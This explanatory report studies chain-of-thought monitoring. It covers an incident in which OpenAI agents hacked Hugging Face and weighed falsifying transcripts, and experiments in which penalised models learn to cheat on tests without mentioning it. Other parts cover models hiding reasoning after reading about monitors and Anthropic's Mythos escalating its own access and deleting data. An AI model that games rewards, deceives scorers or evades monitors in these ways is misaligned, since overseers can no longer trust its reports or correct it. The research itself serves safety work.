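OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree somewhat about the agents' motives. OpenAI says a primary motive was to find solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted information about the scorer and cared less about stealing answers. Both accounts describe agents trying to get a passing score. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying their transcripts always aimed to deceive the automated scorer, never a human. Some agents, though, gave up their remaining chances on a task so that others could learn from the result, and wrote about helping the "collective".

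These findings call for some caution because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the text. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more text than they could read. The model made errors that took them some time to notice. Other copies of it had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

Even so, knowing an agent's motive narrows down the possible repairs. An agent that wants to escape human control calls for a different remedy from one that will do almost anything to pass a test. OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors to review its training runs and found that related behaviour had been increasing during a run that contributed to the main model. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward. OpenAI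 also found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

In response, OpenAI is extending its use of scorers that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is building training exercises in which agents learn to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. It is also setting thresholds for when to contain a model, correct it during training, or wait until the next run.

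It is unknown whether the retraining will remove the cause. OpenAI says only that rewarding such behaviour "may have contributed" to what the agents did later, and a rising trend during training does not prove more than that. The hundredfold reduction came from the commercial product's instructions and software, so it does not show whether the retraining works. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine how the behaviour arose in training or how OpenAI proposed to fix it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to assess whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes.

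### Whether developers stop

Yudkowsky and Soares ask of a future alarm, "will everyone just stop?" OpenAI stopped parts of its development for a while in the summer of 2026, which disproves the prediction that no company will stop for a warning. Immediately after the incident, it paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until smaller ones had provided more evidence of alignment, and that run was still on hold on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI says the work caused great cost and delay.

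The pause should not, however, be credited to someone having read a model's plan. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A separate model, Astra, appeared likely to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety policy, which had committed the company to pausing development at that point, whatever the model's intentions. A monitor reading chains of thought did not bring the Hugging Face attack to light either. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, after a security alert about unusual use of credentials. The pause shows that a company will slow down after serious harm and under a rule it wrote in advance, but it is weaker evidence of what a company would do if it had only an alarming paragraph in a log.

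Yudkowsky's point 26 also applies if the first developer stops. In his example, DeepMind stops and the world ends because another developer does not. To take invented numbers, if five developers could each build a dangerous system, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping after reading a plan to do harm, all five would stop only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The odds get worse if the others see a chance to overtake, but improve if one company's published findings persuade them to stop, which is a good reason for OpenAI to have let outsiders examine the transcripts.

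The evidence on what can be done is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its models over cyber capabilities. According to the same report, Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled back that promise in February 2026.

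OpenAI used its two weeks to strengthen the security of its research systems, extend its monitoring, and move staff to alignment work. Much of this makes the next bad plan easier to catch and contain, but it will help find a remedy only if the alignment work succeeds. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident is a major warning shot and might be the last we get. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a response between stopping and repairing, in which engineers retrain a model until it no longer triggers alarms because it has learned to hide its thoughts.

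## What happens when training penalises the reasoning a monitor flags

When a monitor flags a model's chain of thought, a developer can lower the reward for it in training. Experiments show that this penalty can reduce cheating, but that the model can also keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. The monitor is then less effective, and the developer has no easy way to find out how much cheating remains.

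### Two ways to avoid the penalty

Once the developer adds the penalty, an attempt at the postage bug scores well if the code passes its tests and the monitor flags nothing. The model can meet both conditions by removing the double surcharge, or by writing a few harmless sentences about surcharges and then hard-coding 26 as the result for 25 kilograms. Training reinforces either approach.

Yudkowsky made this argument in 2022, in point 27 of his list on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partially favours more aligned thoughts and partially favours "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". The point comes from a passage about interpreting the numbers inside a network, but it applies to any detector, including a language model that reads English. His wording doesn't specify which effect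 is larger.

As an invented example, suppose an agent earns an average reward of 0.9 when it plans a cheat in its chain of thought and carries it out. It earns 0.8 when it cheats without writing down the plan, because it bungles the cheat slightly more often, and 0.3 when it works honestly, because the problems are hard. The developer then starts giving flagged runs no reward.

| What the agent does | Reward without the penalty | Chance of a flag | Average reward with the penalty |
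|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 0.9 | 95% | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Cheats without writing it down | 0.8 | 10% | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0% | 0.3 |

The penalty makes open cheating almost worthless, but silent cheating still earns more than twice as much reward as honest work. An agent that learns the highest-reward behaviour will have switched from cheats that the monitor nearly always catches to cheats that it nearly always misses. If easier problems or a more capable agent raised the reward for honest work to 0.9, honest work would earn more than silent cheating, which earns 0.72.

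More generally, let *h* be the reward for honest work, *s* the reward for silent cheating, and *q* the chance that the monitor flags silent cheating. If the monitor never flags honest work, and open cheating no longer pays, honesty is the best-paid behaviour when

*h* > *s*(1 − *q*).

With *h* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.8, the monitor would have to flag more than 62.5 per cent of silent cheats. Better tests could achieve the same result with the original monitor if they cut the reward for silent cheating below about 0.33. The condition does not include the monitor's 95 per cent detection rate for open cheating, so that rate is a poor guide to the penalty's effect.

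### What training finds first

The behaviour with the highest reward may take a while to emerge, because training can reinforce only what the agent tries. Suppose that in 100 early attempts, the agent cheats openly in 60, works honestly in 39 and cheats silently in one. The penalty soon makes open cheating rare, and honest work takes its place because the agent tries it much more often than silent cheating.

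In a simple model of training, however, each round multiplies the odds of silent cheating relative to honest work by *e*^(0.72 − 0.3), or about 1.5. Silent cheating would overtake honest work in the ninth round, or in the twentieth if it had started out a hundred times rarer. Starting out rare therefore only delays silent cheating, unless the agent never happens to try it or the developer stops training first.

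The blogger Zvi describes the same order of events in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. A model under a little pressure avoids getting caught by not cheating, but under much more pressure it learns to fool the monitor, a solution that is harder to find in training and earns more reward.

### OpenAI's experiment

Baker and colleagues tested such a penalty on a less advanced agent than the one whose training they had monitored. This agent also had to make all the tests in a codebase pass. The researchers instructed it in the prompt not to edit the tests or the program that ran them, but deliberately left both editable.

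This let them measure cheating without a monitor. They counted a run as cheating if the final code passed every test but failed at least one after they reversed the agent's changes to the tests. The measure misses other cheats, such as hard-coding an expected value, but they found by inspection that editing the tests was the cheat the agent learned most easily.

One agent was rewarded just for passing the tests. It cheated more and more as training went on, so openly that the GPT-4o monitor caught nearly every case by reading only the agent's reasoning. Another agent was rewarded only if it passed the tests and the same monitor flagged nothing.

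The penalised agent produced more honest solutions throughout training and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheats that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. Baker and colleagues plot the cheating rates as curves and give no percentages in the text. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the penalty "doesn’t stop the majority of misbehavior".

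OpenAI published an example from each agent. The unpenalised agent wrote that it could define a function to skip all the tests, and then did so. The penalised agent began with "Nothing problematic here" and worked through why a counter in the program went up when it shouldn't. Then it deleted the check on the counter. The last line of its reasoning hinted at this by mentioning a "test adapted to behavior" as an alternative to fixing the code, but someone who read only the reasoning could not have been confident that the agent was about to cheat.

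Someone who also read the edit would have found the cheating much easier to detect. Baker and colleagues hid the agent's actions from the monitor to study the effect on reasoning alone, and they acknowledge that such simple cheats succeeded only because of this. More complex cheats may be harder to hide if they require written planning, though Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models improve.

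The researchers also used the monitor to filter finished solutions. Each agent could attempt a problem up to 32 times, stopping when the monitor accepted a solution. Early in training, the penalised agent solved more problems honestly than the unpenalised one and got no more cheats through the filter. About a quarter of the way through training, the cheating rate among the penalised agent's accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the unpenalised agent's stayed low. By the middle of training, however, the unpenalised agent often failed to produce anything the monitor would accept. A developer who would rather have no answer than a hidden cheat would still prefer the unpenalised agent.

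### What OpenAI recommended

Developers may be tempted to use the penalty because it produces additional honest solutions. Baker and colleagues think developers may have to forgo such gains to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, which would mean using slightly weaker models or paying more to run them. They call this a "monitorability tax", a term OpenAI later used for the cost of running a smaller model for longer.

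OpenAI recommended against applying strong pressure to the chains of thought of frontier reasoning models. It advised "extreme caution" even with light pressure, because it is hard to tell when a model begins to hide its intent. Developers who don't want to show users the raw reasoning can have a separate model summarise or clean it up. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that penalising only the agent's outputs can also make its reasoning less revealing.

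Zvi goes further and says that developers should never train on what they learn from inspecting a model's reasoning. He quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, who concludes that training against a *static* monitor will probably produce a model that cheats in secret. This leaves open whether a monitor that improved along with the agent would do better, and Baker and colleagues didn't test that. Zvi also quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who agrees that it is probably better not to train against the chain of thought but warns that this is not a complete solution. A sufficiently smart deceptive model could leave its deception out of the text even if no penalty had taught it to.

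### When the penalty conflicts with the task

Models learned to hide their reasoning in only some of the experiments that gave them an incentive to. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* and develop it in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*. They divide the reward into an output reward, which depends only on the final result, and a reasoning reward, which depends only on the chain of thought. The output reward shapes the computation that produces the answer, while the reasoning reward shapes the text of the chain of thought. They expect the model to become harder to monitor if text that earns the reasoning reward cannot describe the computation that earns the output reward.

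| Relation between the two rewards | Example | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | The monitor penalises talk of cheating, while cheating passes the tests | Harder |
| Orthogonal | The model earns a reward for writing only in capitals, and can still announce a cheat in capitals | No change |
| Aligned | The model earns a reward for sound steps, which also lead to better answers | Easier |

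Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, a monitor looked for reasoning about a backdoor in code (a hidden way in for an attacker). In the other, a model had to track a series of coin flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. Monitorability collapsed when the two rewards were in conflict, and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. One of the conflicting rewards was a length penalty, which led the model to use abbreviations that obscured what it was reasoning about. So a reward can damage monitoring even if it has nothing to do with misbehaviour.

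Models were also much harder to train on conflicting rewards, because they tend strongly to reason transparently and overcoming this took a lot of pressure. Kaufmann and colleagues think this helps explain why models in the earlier experiments did not learn to hide anything. It also means that a reassuring result may not last, since the agent in the invented example would have looked honest to anyone who stopped training after five rounds.

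The framework assumes that the model's reasoning is transparent at the start, and it mainly concerns tasks where the important computation happens in the chain of thought. A developer may also not know enough to apply it, because the same penalty can belong in different rows of the table depending on the tests. If the postage tests check every weight, only a correct repair will pass, and the agent can describe that repair without mentioning a cheat, so the penalty doesn't conflict with the output reward. If the tests check only one parcel, a penalty on planning to special-case that parcel does conflict with it. The developer therefore has to know whether the agent can cheat the tests before classifying the penalty, and with that knowledge could fix the tests instead.

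### What helps a penalty work

The invented example's condition, that honest work must earn more reward than undetected cheating, has a close parallel in a real experiment. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. The model worked without a chain of thought, so their monitors examined its answers or activations. The study is therefore related evidence rather than a replication of Baker and colleagues' result.

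A correct solution earned 3 points, plus 0.5 because the code compiled. The model could earn the same 3.5 points by overwriting the function that ran the tests, and without a monitor it learned to do so in all ten training runs. Wong and colleagues then simulated a monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time and made its mistakes at random. Their estimates of what each behaviour earned correspond to a penalty of 3 points per flag:

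- A cheat earned 3.5 − (0.9 × 3) = 0.8.
- An honest attempt solved the problem about 35 per cent of the time and drew a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, so it earned 0.5 + (0.35 × 3) − (0.1 × 3) = 1.25.

Honest work therefore received more reward. The simulated monitor suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulated monitor's mistakes being random, so that the model couldn't learn to exploit them as it could the real monitors' systematic ones. When the judge was a language model, 29 per cent of the cheating answers had an explanation after the code, compared with 5 per cent in unmonitored training. Some of the cheating programs printed "All tests passed!" Answers with such features were slightly more likely to fool the judge.

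Light or infrequent penalties did not reduce cheating. Heavier penalties did, but when the monitor was a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations), they also tended to make the model shift its activations so that the probe no longer detected the cheating. At one of the heaviest settings, 40 per cent of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers.

Easier problems helped more, as the condition would predict. When the model could solve 49 per cent of the problems at the start instead of 20 per cent, only 60 per cent of unmonitored runs ended in cheating. Doubling the length of training made little difference, which suggests the easier problems did more than delay the cheating.

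Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to a task in which the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. They used easier problems, a more capable judge and a lower threshold for flags. Together, these changes reduced the rate of cheating by 86 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, whereas the original judge had not reduced cheating at all. The penalty can work in some settings, although the researchers caution that the task must still be designed carefully.

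Keeping the model close to its starting point may also help. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, review an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) that penalised deception detected by probes. Honest behaviour emerged when both the penalty and the training pull towards the model's original behaviour were strong enough. When that pull was weak, cheating and evasion were common. This fits the idea that silent cheating often departs further from a model's existing behaviour than honest work does. Zhou and Tao also cite MacDermott and colleagues (2025), who found that training models against a monitor could make them harder to monitor, even after allowing for differences in accuracy.

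### Why the developer can't tell how much the penalty helped

One might reply that less cheating is still an improvement, even if the cheating that remains is hidden. Baker and colleagues' agent did, after all, cheat less and solve more problems honestly. The difficulty is that a developer who relies on the monitor can't measure the improvement. Leaving aside false alarms,

share of runs flagged = cheating rate × share of cheats the monitor catches.

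Suppose an agent cheats in 600 of 1,000 runs before the penalty, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of the cheats, or 570. After training with the penalty, the monitor flags only 10 runs. If it still catches 95 per cent of the cheats, the agent now cheats in about 11 runs and the penalty has worked. If it now catches only 2 per cent, the agent still cheats in 500. The developer sees 10 flags in both cases, because the penalty rewards the agent both for cheating less and for cheating in ways the monitor misses. An unflagged run never proved that the agent had good goals, and after this training it may not be good evidence that the agent behaved well either.

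Zhou and Tao found a similar ambiguity in a small experiment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on short programming problems with one visible test, which the model could pass by hard-coding the expected answer, and further hidden tests. Their main monitor cut the reasoning off partway, had the model answer from there, and gave a high score if that answer matched the final one. A hard-coded answer is available from the start, so a model that plans to use one may settle on it early. The monitor did not look for incriminating sentences. Training penalised attempts that the monitor scored above the average for their problem.

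They ran two versions of this monitor three times each, changing only the random seed between runs. The median score at the end was zero in all six runs, but the share of answers that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one ranged from 9 to 94 per cent, compared with 98 per cent in a run without a monitor. The median score therefore did not distinguish the three runs with much less cheating from the three with only slightly less. In one of the latter, all 128 final chains of thought they sampled opened by describing the function's definition, which postponed the hard-coded answer until after the monitor's cutoff.

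Six runs are too few to show how often such a penalty works, and with more training the three better runs might have ended up like the other three. The penalty also compared each attempt only with others on the same problem, which made a score near zero easy to reach. These limits don't weaken the main finding that the same low score can accompany very different amounts of cheating.

A low score may also mean that the monitor is broken. Zhou and Tao trained three more runs against a probe that had detected cheating fairly well before training. But during training the probe read the activations at a different point in the text, and its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. All three runs ended with cheating rates of 95 to 97 per cent.

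Tricks that fool one monitor can also fool a second. In three of the runs that Wong and colleagues trained against a language-model judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in the training, fell by 30 to 34 per cent on the same runs. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have reduced the loss of accuracy.

Zhou and Tao detected cheating with hidden tests, and Baker and colleagues detected it by reversing edits to the tests. Both checks worked because the researchers had designed the task around a cheat they could recognise. A developer with such a check would usually do better to use part of it in the scoring, keep the rest for evaluation, and avoid penalising the reasoning. Baker and colleagues point out that developers with a check that worked on every task could stop training before the model learned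 to hide its cheating, and so keep the gain in performance. They warn that no such check may be available as tasks and cheats become more complex.

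## How reasoning becomes less readable without a deliberate penalty, and attempts to prevent it

A developer who follows OpenAI's advice and never penalises a chain of thought can still end up with reasoning that is of little use to a monitor. Researchers have produced this result by rewarding only a model's outputs, by scoring a task wrongly, and by training models on documents about monitoring. Anthropic has also accidentally let some of its graders see the reasoning. "Less readable" is a loose description, because in most of these cases a person could still follow every sentence, but the reasoning leaves out information about what the model is about to do.

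### How training on outputs reaches the reasoning

Suppose a developer adds a reviewer that reads only the postage agent's final message to the shop owner and lowers the reward if the message admits to special-casing a test. The agent soon learns to write "Corrected the price for heavy parcels" whatever it has done. Its chain of thought can change too, even though nobody scores it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the message, so a habit of not mentioning special cases can spread from the message to the reasoning. The model also writes the message with the reasoning still in its context, so reasoning that contains "I will return 26 for that weight" makes an admission more likely. Attempts containing that sentence therefore lose reward more often, and training makes the sentence rarer.

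In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori and colleagues showed that supervising a model's outputs can also obfuscate its reasoning. Hadida and colleagues (2026), cited in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), found that this obfuscation can generalise to tasks not seen in training. If so, a developer can't contain the damage by monitoring more closely the tasks on which it scored outputs.

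Reasoning can become uninformative even when the model is not rewarded for hiding misbehavior. In their earlier paper on information theory, Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on hard mathematics problems with a scorer that accepted either the right answer or any negative number. Hints in the prompt encouraged the model to try negative answers. A monitor read the reasoning and judged whether the model was solving the problem or exploiting the scorer's flaw, but this judgment did not affect the reward. The monitor's accuracy still fell sharply during training. The model wrote plausible working, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw.

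The same thing happened when a model had to translate theorems into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and the reward depended only on whether the translation compiled. An empty theorem compiles, so it earned full reward.

A likely reason is that these shortcuts require no intermediate steps. A chain of thought that contributes nothing to the answer can still look like an ordinary solution. The finished models scored 3.97 and 4.00 out of 4 for legibility on the two tasks, but only 2.1 and 1.0 for *coverage*, which measures how completely the reasoning accounts for the answer.

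### Faulty rewards

A scorer that accepts any negative number is an example of reward misspecification. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested how much misspecified rewards harm monitoring. Using three open models and three tasks, they trained two copies of each model on identical prompts, one with a correct reward and one with a faulty one.

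| Task | What the prompt asks for | What the faulty reward pays for | How often the model did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | An answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
| Judging | Scores for two answers that people liked equally | Favouring Gemini's answer over Claude's | 93–100% |
| Coding | A program that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 59–67% |

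The copies with the correct reward did these things in at most 15 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Luna monitored the runs by reading the aim of the task and the chain of thought, and flagged only 18 per cent of the violations on average. It averaged 0.13 on a version of the g-mean² score, compared with about 0.25 for flagging runs by coin flip.

Models sometimes wrote three times the permitted length after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored only about a tenth of a point higher than GPT-4.1 mini overall. It did no better on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer.

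Yan and Hewitt think this happens because models reason mainly about what is in their prompts, which doesn't include the reward. Training can make answers longer without the model ever writing that longer answers earn more reward. The working-memory argument offers little reassurance here, because a model can write too much or favour one company without planning.

These rewards are more perverse than most real mistakes. The coding reward gave nothing for a correct program, whereas a thin set of postage tests rewards an honest repair as well as a cheat. The experiments don't show how much a milder fault would reduce monitorability. But the failure doesn't depend on the prompt contradicting the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt and kept the faulty reward, the average score was 0.19, compared with 0.21 before.

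### Documents about monitoring

Training on text that describes a monitor can also teach a model to hide its reasoning. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels trained models on invented documents that taught them to conceal known product defects from customers. They then trained one version of each model on more documents of the same kind. They trained a second version on documents about a monitor that searches chains of thought for signs of concealment, and about models being shut down when it finds such signs. Both versions were trained on the same number of documents, and neither version's training included examples of reasoning.

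In all eight models, reading about the monitor increased the amount of deception that the monitor missed. For GPT-OSS-120B, undetected deception rose from 3.1 to 50.9 per cent of cases with a defect. The version that had read about the monitor deceived customers somewhat less often than the version that had not, in about 38 per cent of all responses compared with 46. But the monitor caught only a third of its deceptions, compared with almost all of the other version's.

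The version that knew about the monitor apparently still used its reasoning to deceive customers about the defect, although much of the reasoning text could have come from a case without a defect. With reasoning switched off, it deceived customers in 16.6 per cent of responses. With reasoning on, undetected deceptions alone made up 25.7 per cent of responses.

Hiding was harder when the task required more reasoning. In another experiment, the model had to construct a complete command for stealing credentials. Giving it information about the monitor reduced detection by 7.4 per cent on turns where it carried out the theft and by 22.5 per cent on other turns, where it had only stopped making unnecessary mentions of the theft. This fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction between needing to reason in text and tending to do so. Models that were better at following instructions about how to write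 their reasoning also tended to hide more (a correlation of 0.80 across the eight models).

A commenter on Haskins and colleagues' summary suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had instructions not to reveal internal information, and it may have applied them to its chain of thought once it believed outsiders could read it. Haskins and colleagues are unsure whether the models were reasoning about the monitor or had just learned to avoid a concept. The monitor loses the same information in either case, but the innocent explanation gives less reason to suspect a hidden goal.

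The experiment exposes a model to a much higher concentration of text about monitoring than ordinary training data would. Haskins and colleagues present it as showing that models can learn this, and do not claim that today's models probably have.

### Anthropic's training errors

Anthropic states in its report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview that it does not train against chain-of-thought monitoring, with two exceptions. First, filters that could see the reasoning selected some transcripts of older models as training examples. Second, the technical error behind the 8 per cent figure let the code that computes rewards see the chain of thought. This error affected training on operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

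How much this mattered depends on whether the reasoning could affect the graders' scores. A program that checks the total in a spreadsheet would give the same score regardless of the reasoning. But Anthropic says that in some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which score how good a response seems, and these might well give a lower score when the reasoning includes a plan to cut corners. Anthropic accepts that the error put some training pressure on the chain of thought, but does not know whether it significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons.

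Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. With long chains of thought, it succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with about zero for earlier models. Anthropic also replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. Its performance did not suffer, so it was probably not hiding useful information in its exact wording. Neither test isolates the effect of the error, which would require a comparison with a model trained without it.

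Redwood Research counts this as at least the second independent accident of its kind at Anthropic. An earlier error had exposed reasoning to graders in less than 0.01 per cent of the samples used to train Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also been able to see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic was unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood argues that such an accident is mainly embarrassing today but could be catastrophic with a more dangerous model, particularly once developers hand much of their work to AI systems. It also commends Anthropic for reporting the errors and notes that the company relies little on chains of thought in its case for safety.

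Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, largely because of spillover from training on outputs. If so, the errors may not be the main problem. Anthropic describes one way such spillover could happen. Mythos Preview sometimes writes text that resembles its reasoning in replies to users. Training can make that text more user-friendly, and the change may carry over to the real chain of thought. Early in training, Mythos Preview also learned from transcripts of older models, which had learned from still older ones. Training gave the oldest models in this line incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

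### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

The direct way to guard against an accident like Anthropic's is to check what the graders receive. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random samples of their exact input. If 8 per cent of inputs contain a chain of thought, the chance that none of the 100 samples contains one is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02 per cent. The same inspection would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of catching the earlier error. An automated test could find such rare cases by changing only the chain of thought in a stored run and recomputing the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader probably has access to the reasoning.

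Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that building a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of weeks. That is little work, though nobody has measured how much monitorability such a process would preserve. Hiding the reasoning from graders also doesn't address faulty rewards, documents about monitoring, or spillover from outputs.

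Anthropic took a different precaution when early versions of Mythos Preview began escalating their own access and deleting things they should not have. It added training tasks that penalise this behaviour but give no reward for finishing the job. A penalty encourages concealment when undetected misbehaviour brings more reward than honest work, and in these tasks it brings no extra reward. All the severe incidents that Anthropic observed came from versions that predated some of its most effective interventions. This is encouraging, but not a controlled comparison. Anthropic designed the new tasks to differ from its tests and did not try to reproduce the settings in which its staff had seen the worst behaviour, so it infers that any later improvement in similar settings must have carried over from the training tasks.

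### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Another approach is to pay the model for informative reasoning. Anwar and colleagues give the model the same prompt *x* several times, which produces chains of thought *z*₁ to *zₙ*, each with its own output. They then calculate how much more probable an output *o* is after its own chain of thought *z* than after the average one:

reward = log π(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log [(1/*n*) Σₖ π(*o* | *x*, *z*ₖ)],

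where π is the probability that the model assigns to the output. The average of this quantity estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, the quantity that limits what any monitor can learn.

Suppose the postage agent makes four attempts, and one adds a special case for 25 kilograms. If that edit has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three chains of thought, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If all four attempts begin with the same vague paragraph about surcharges, the edit is equally probable after each, and the reward is zero. The reward is therefore higher when the model's reasoning varies with what it is about to do, and nobody has to label any edit as a cheat to calculate it.

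Anwar and colleagues added this reward to training that also penalised flagged reasoning, the kind of training in which Baker and colleagues' agent had learned to hide its cheating. They used 16 attempts per prompt. The model unlearned its cheating on simple programming problems and never began to cheat on the mathematics problems. On the Lean task it still cheated, but much less than without the new reward. On the first two tasks, the monitor's final accuracy came close to what Anwar and colleagues achieved by rewarding the model directly whenever the monitor was right, which requires knowing the truth about every attempt.

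Coverage scores reflect how complete a judge finds the reasoning, and they can rise even when the reasoning is misleading. On mathematics, the penalty alone raised coverage from 2.1 to 3.3 but made the monitor less accurate, presumably because fuller working hid the model's actual reasoning more convincingly. Adding the new reward barely changed coverage but kept the monitor accurate.

A model might also game the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on difficult science questions, sometimes describing the reward in the prompt. When they told the model that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55 per cent of the chains of thought contained the answer at least twice, up from 4 per cent with an ordinary prompt. A judge found a deliberate attempt to exploit the grader in only about 1 per cent. They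 see no meaningful effect on the estimated information, although the estimate was about a quarter higher with that prompt.

This training may reduce accuracy. With the ordinary prompt, the model answered 82 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 91 per cent for a model trained on correctness alone. The gap did not appear with the prompts that described the reward.

Another weakness of the formula is that the reward would be zero if all 16 attempts contained the same cheat and every chain of thought made it equally probable, even if the reasoning admitted the cheat. The method encourages a model to make its different actions distinguishable, which is weaker than encouraging it to admit to cheating.

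### Restoring monitorability after training

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues apply this reward in a separate stage after ordinary training, with no reward for the task itself. The stage concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, so the model can't raise its average by improving ones that are already clear. A constraint keeps the outputs that follow any given chain of thought close to what the original model would have produced. Without it, the model could develop a private code in which "check the surcharge" means "special-case the test".

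They tried the method on two models that had learned to hide misbehaviour. One was a small Qwen model, trained against a monitor until it cheated on programming tests without mentioning the cheating. The other was GPT-OSS-120B, trained with Haskins and colleagues' recipe until it denied product defects. The last column of the table is the product of the averages in the other two columns.

| Model | Share of runs with misbehaviour | Share of these the monitor caught | Missed per 1,000 runs |
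|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats on tests, before | 86% | 1% | about 850 |
| Cheats on tests, after | 27% | 37% | about 170 |
| Denies defects, before | 56% | 40% | about 340 |
| Denies defects, after | 25% | 93% | about 17 |

In the programming task, correct solutions rose from 11 to 49 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 3 to 4 per cent. Without the constraint, the monitor caught more than half of the remaining cheats but also raised false alarms on 20 per cent of the other runs, and only 21 per cent of solutions were correct. For the model that denied defects, however, dropping the constraint worked better, and the denials stopped.

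The method's effect on new tasks was positive but smaller. Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which made it slightly less monitorable, and then applied the new stage using one set of science questions. On a harder selection of similar questions, the new stage recovered 56 per cent of the lost monitorability while keeping 80 per cent of the savings in length. It recovered 42 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and 24 per cent on competition mathematics. All of these losses were small, with the science monitorability score, for example, having fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

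The main drawback is longer reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues applied the stage to a version of GPT-OSS-120B whose reasoning had not been shortened, the average chain of thought grew from 71 to as many as 115 sentences. They also used Du and colleagues' method to check whether the reasoning influenced the answer. When a smaller model answered ethical questions from Scruples with a cue in the prompt, the share of chains of thought with at least one consequential passage rose from 24 to 32 per cent. That difference is within the margin of error, and the reasoning had more than doubled in length.

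In these experiments, researchers deliberately introduced the models' problems. Anwar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the gains extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents, or survive further training and pressure to evade a monitor. A developer that applied this stage and then resumed reinforcement learning with tests that check too little might lose the gains.

### Teaching the model what its reward pays for

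As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt propose putting a description of the reward in the prompt, since they think models reason about what is there. Nobody knows in advance what a faulty reward favors, so a language model has to infer it using outputs from across a training run and their rewards. The model writes eight possible descriptions, and Yan and Hewitt keep the one that most increases an untrained model's reward when added to its prompt. For the coding task, they kept a description of the reward as "effectively inverted relative to the stated intent".

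They then train the original model again, with the description in the prompt for half of the attempts. They leave the description out when they adjust the weights, so the model learns to mention the reward on its own. Afterwards the reasoning included sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The share of violations that the monitor caught rose from 18 to 85 per cent, and the average g-mean² score rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

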